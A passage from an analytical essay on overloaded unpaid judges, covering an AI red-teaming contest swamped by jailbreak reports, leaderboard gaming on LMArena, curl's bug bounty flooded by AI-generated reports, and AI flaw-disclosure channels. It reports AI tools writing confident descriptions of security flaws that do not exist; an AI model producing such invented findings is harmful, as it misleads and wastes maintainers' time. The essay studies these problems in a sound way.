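The change frustrated a security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks, but the engineer went on to win two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The other $350 of the engineer's $2,350 total came from smaller prizes, equivalent to seven at $50. McGregor and colleagues think the small prizes kept the engineer going long enough to produce the better reports.

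The panel received a flood of jailbreaks mainly because it offered a reward for something easy to produce, not because it judged carelessly. It could withdraw that reward overnight, which a journal can't do because universities and funders largely determine what a publication is worth.

More judges might not have been enough for a less specialised crowd. Most participants were hackers with similar interests, and the panel had legal experts available. McGregor and colleagues expect the general public to send more varied reports, some of which would need judges with medical or cultural knowledge.

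### A leaderboard with unpaid judges

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by how much people like their answers. A high rank is no evidence that a model is safe, but like peer review, the leaderboard relies on unpaid judges and lets developers try repeatedly. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

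In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of two million of these contests. They found that a few developers could test many versions of a model privately and put only one on the public leaderboard. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten, and no academic lab tested any.

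To test how much luck could raise a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. A developer that can choose between the two scores will prefer the higher one.

If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best gains more, and part of that gain reflects a better model. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, the total gain from 20 versions is about 50 points, although their summary of findings gives about 100 points from ten.

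The operators disputed the larger figure. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the numbers in the original simulation were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. They also said that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this misses the point, since a developer can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score. Willison is right about the incentive, but how much luck raises the public score depends on whether that score includes votes from the private tests. If it uses only new votes, the gain from luck should disappear on average, leaving only the real improvement.

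LMArena also complained that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at under 9% when it was 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of definitions. The lower one counts only fully open-source models, and Singh and colleagues' own estimate rises to 38.6% when models with freely downloadable weights are included. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies is easy to repeat.

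Overload can make a leaderboard less accurate even if voters never tire. Suppose developers enter twice as many versions of their models while the number of votes stays the same. Each version then gets half as many votes, which makes the random error in its score 41% larger. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, the amount by which chance lifts the best copy's score above the model's true score rises from about 21 points to 30, giving developers more reason to enter extra versions. A leaderboard also has only one first place, and in Bergstrom and Gross's model, a limited number of places makes noise attractive to applicants.

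Nobody has shown that developers respond this way. They have to choose between versions of a model anyway, and users' votes are a convenient way to do it. Testing private versions also gives them users' questions, which are useful for training. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Meta could therefore have had good reasons to enter 27 versions even if luck had not affected the scores.

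Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to cap private testing, for instance at three versions per developer at a time. The Decoder reported that LMArena's operators were reviewing some of the recommendations, including fairer rules for which models users see. The operators also said they tried to meet all requests for testing "within our capacity". In December 2025, LMArena still let developers test unreleased models anonymously, and its rules for choosing which models to show still gave extra weight to the ten highest-ranked.

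### Bounties and invented bugs

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. It isn't an AI model, but its maintainers have published unusually detailed figures on what AI-written reports do to a small group of judges.

From 2019 the curl project paid people who found security flaws, roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. In the period covered by daniel.haxx.se's *curl bug-bounty stats*, the team received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, about 15%.

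By July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports to curl had turned out to be genuine. About a fifth were what its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called AI slop, such as confident descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

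Each report therefore took the team between 1.5 and 12 hours. One report in 20 identified a genuine flaw, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours judging reports for each flaw it confirmed.

Most of the money went to the reporters. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded the rewards, also gave the project 20% of the money for each bounty. But the project received nothing for reviewing the 95% of reports it rejected, even though those took most of the team's work.

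Weak reports could be worth sending even if the team reviewed them carefully. The average reward was $1,220, so even a 1% chance of winning was worth about $12. AI had also cut the time needed to write a report to a few minutes. In the overload model, this is a sharp drop in the cost of submitting, *c*, which raises the load even when reviewers are as accurate as before.

Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare their use of AI, and he also tried banning offenders and shaming them publicly. According to the Linux news site LWN, people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports, and anyone he banned could open a new account the next day.

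He also considered a deposit that reporters would get back if their report was sound. With a $50 deposit, someone with a 1% chance of the average reward would lose about $37 per report on average, while someone with an even chance would gain $585. The deposit resembles the penalty for rejected patent applications that Caillaud and Duchêne favour. Stenberg thought it would be a hostile step for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the platform that received its reports, had a way to collect the money.

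### Better reports, heavier load

The project ended its rewards on February 1, 2026. Submissions fell at first, although Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted that some slop was still arriving. Then they rose well above their old level.

| Period | Rewards | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years of the bounty | Yes | About 6 a month | 15% |
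| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | 5% |
| April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | No | More than 1 a day | — |
| Several days in October 2026 | No | About 10 a day | — |
| Week to November 21, 2026 | No | 8 | None |

The new reports were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the slop had stopped being a problem by April. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

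Ending the rewards may not have caused this. AI tools were improving at the same time, and people from more than two dozen other software projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Removing the money clearly didn't keep the load down. People had other reasons to report flaws, such as public credit, and good reports had become easy to produce.

Good reports can overload a team more than bad ones. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that each issue takes hours to days of work and that higher-quality reports take longer. In the journal model, reviewers are overloaded with weak papers that their authors should have held back. Most of curl's new reports identified a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, so better self-screening would have removed much less of the work than it would at a journal.

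In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting reports for a month, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced the break in mid-June, and the maintainers came back from it rested. Any company worried about flaws in curl could have bought a contract, but none did, according to his *What the bliss taught us* (2026). This is small but direct evidence that a shortage of judges doesn't automatically raise what people will pay for them.

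The relief did not last. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote on October 20 that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. From October 26, the project asked people to publicly report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg also planned to reject more reports about combinations of settings that no real user would choose.

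Opening the work to the public did bring in help. By November 21, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record, and five newcomers had each made at least ten accepted changes (Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*). The pool of unpaid workers had grown without wages to attract them, more than one would expect from the journal model. AI probably also contributed to this growth, because many of the newcomers used it.

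Experienced people can remain in short supply even when plenty of others want to help, because newcomers need supervision. Stenberg was spending more time reviewing newcomers' work, and in October the project had limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

We don't know whether the overloaded curl team judged reports less accurately. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic's free scanning service sent the team 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email in November. The team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg attributes the low confirmation rate partly to the project's stricter requirements. Weaker reports or hurried judging could also explain it, and we can't tell which from the figures alone. By December 5 another 25 findings had arrived, and the team postponed them until after its next release.

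The one way mistakes at curl could create more work is through incomplete fixes. Whenever the project publishes a set of fixes, researchers feed them to AI models to look for similar flaws and for anything the fixes missed. A rushed fix that left a related flaw in place could therefore bring in another report, which would be a different form of the overload loop. But Stenberg doesn't blame hurry for incomplete fixes, and researchers can use even a perfect fix to look for similar flaws elsewhere.

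### Reporting AI flaws without an invitation

People who find flaws in AI models on their own initiative have had less support than people who find them in ordinary software. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop where speakers called for better legal protection and common standards for outside testers. Software security already had reporting channels and bounties. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that he reported AI vulnerabilities by writing a paper and posting it online.

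There are now many channels for reporting flaws in AI models, but they are poorly coordinated. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from seven questions to 53, and a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models generally had to fill in a separate form for each company.

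One proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, adapts software security procedures to AI. The developer documents what its model should and shouldn't do, automated checks verify reports, and a panel rules on them. The 2024 DEF CON contest tested this approach. Its software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't support a claim by showing only the model's failures.

Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting flaws after consulting 49 experts. Reporters had asked for a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to sort them. The first few questions classify the flaw, and the rest cover only what is relevant to that kind of flaw. The form requires six answers, and the reporter can send the completed report to several developers and databases at once.

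This should help judges sort reports, but it also makes reporting easier, and curl's experience suggests that the number of reports could then grow faster than the capacity to read them. A report sent to five companies may need five assessments, when before, the researcher might have given up after the first form. Recipients could avoid much of that work by sharing their assessments, just as journals could save reviewers' time by passing on reviews of rejected papers. Eight of the 12 existing channels already coordinate with other organisations in some way.

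Automated checks would mostly catch reports of a kind already rare at curl. AI tools now often supply a working demonstration of the flaw, so the hard part is deciding whether the flaw matters. Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at distinguishing a vulnerability from a bug. The DEF CON judges had similar difficulty deciding which answers were harmful, since some were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others were taboo in one culture and acceptable in another.

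McGregor and colleagues also recommend reputation systems, which would reduce the panel's work by filtering out people with a poor record. curl's reporters had reputation scores on HackerOne, but these did little to deter people who could start again with a new account. Limiting how many reports a newcomer can have open might work better, because it reduces the load from each new account without excluding anyone.

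### Overload without the full loop

None of these cases shows all four parts of the loop.

| Case | Demand rises | Judges become less accurate under load | Errors bring in more work | Pay doesn't enlarge the pool of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2024 | Yes, after the $50 prize | Not measured | No sign; the prize did | Not tested in two days |
| LMArena | Many private versions, but no trend measured | Likely if votes are spread more thinly | Plausible, not shown | Yes, voters are unpaid |
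| curl | Yes | Not measured | Possible through incomplete fixes | Yes, though unpaid help grew |
| AI flaw reports | No figures | No figures | No figures | Depends on the channel |

LMArena comes closest to the overload loop because developers who enter more versions of a model have more chances of a lucky high score. Its operators could test whether noisier scores lead developers to enter more versions by publishing how many private versions each developer enters and how many votes each version gets. If developers entered more versions when votes per version fell, and the total number of models in development hadn't changed, noise would be a likely cause.

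curl is the clearest case of overload. At $100 an hour, the judging behind each confirmed flaw in 2025 would have cost between $3,000 and $24,000, compared with an average reward of $1,220. A sponsor who offers prizes for flaws in AI models should expect the judging to cost more than the prizes, and should pay for it before the reports arrive.
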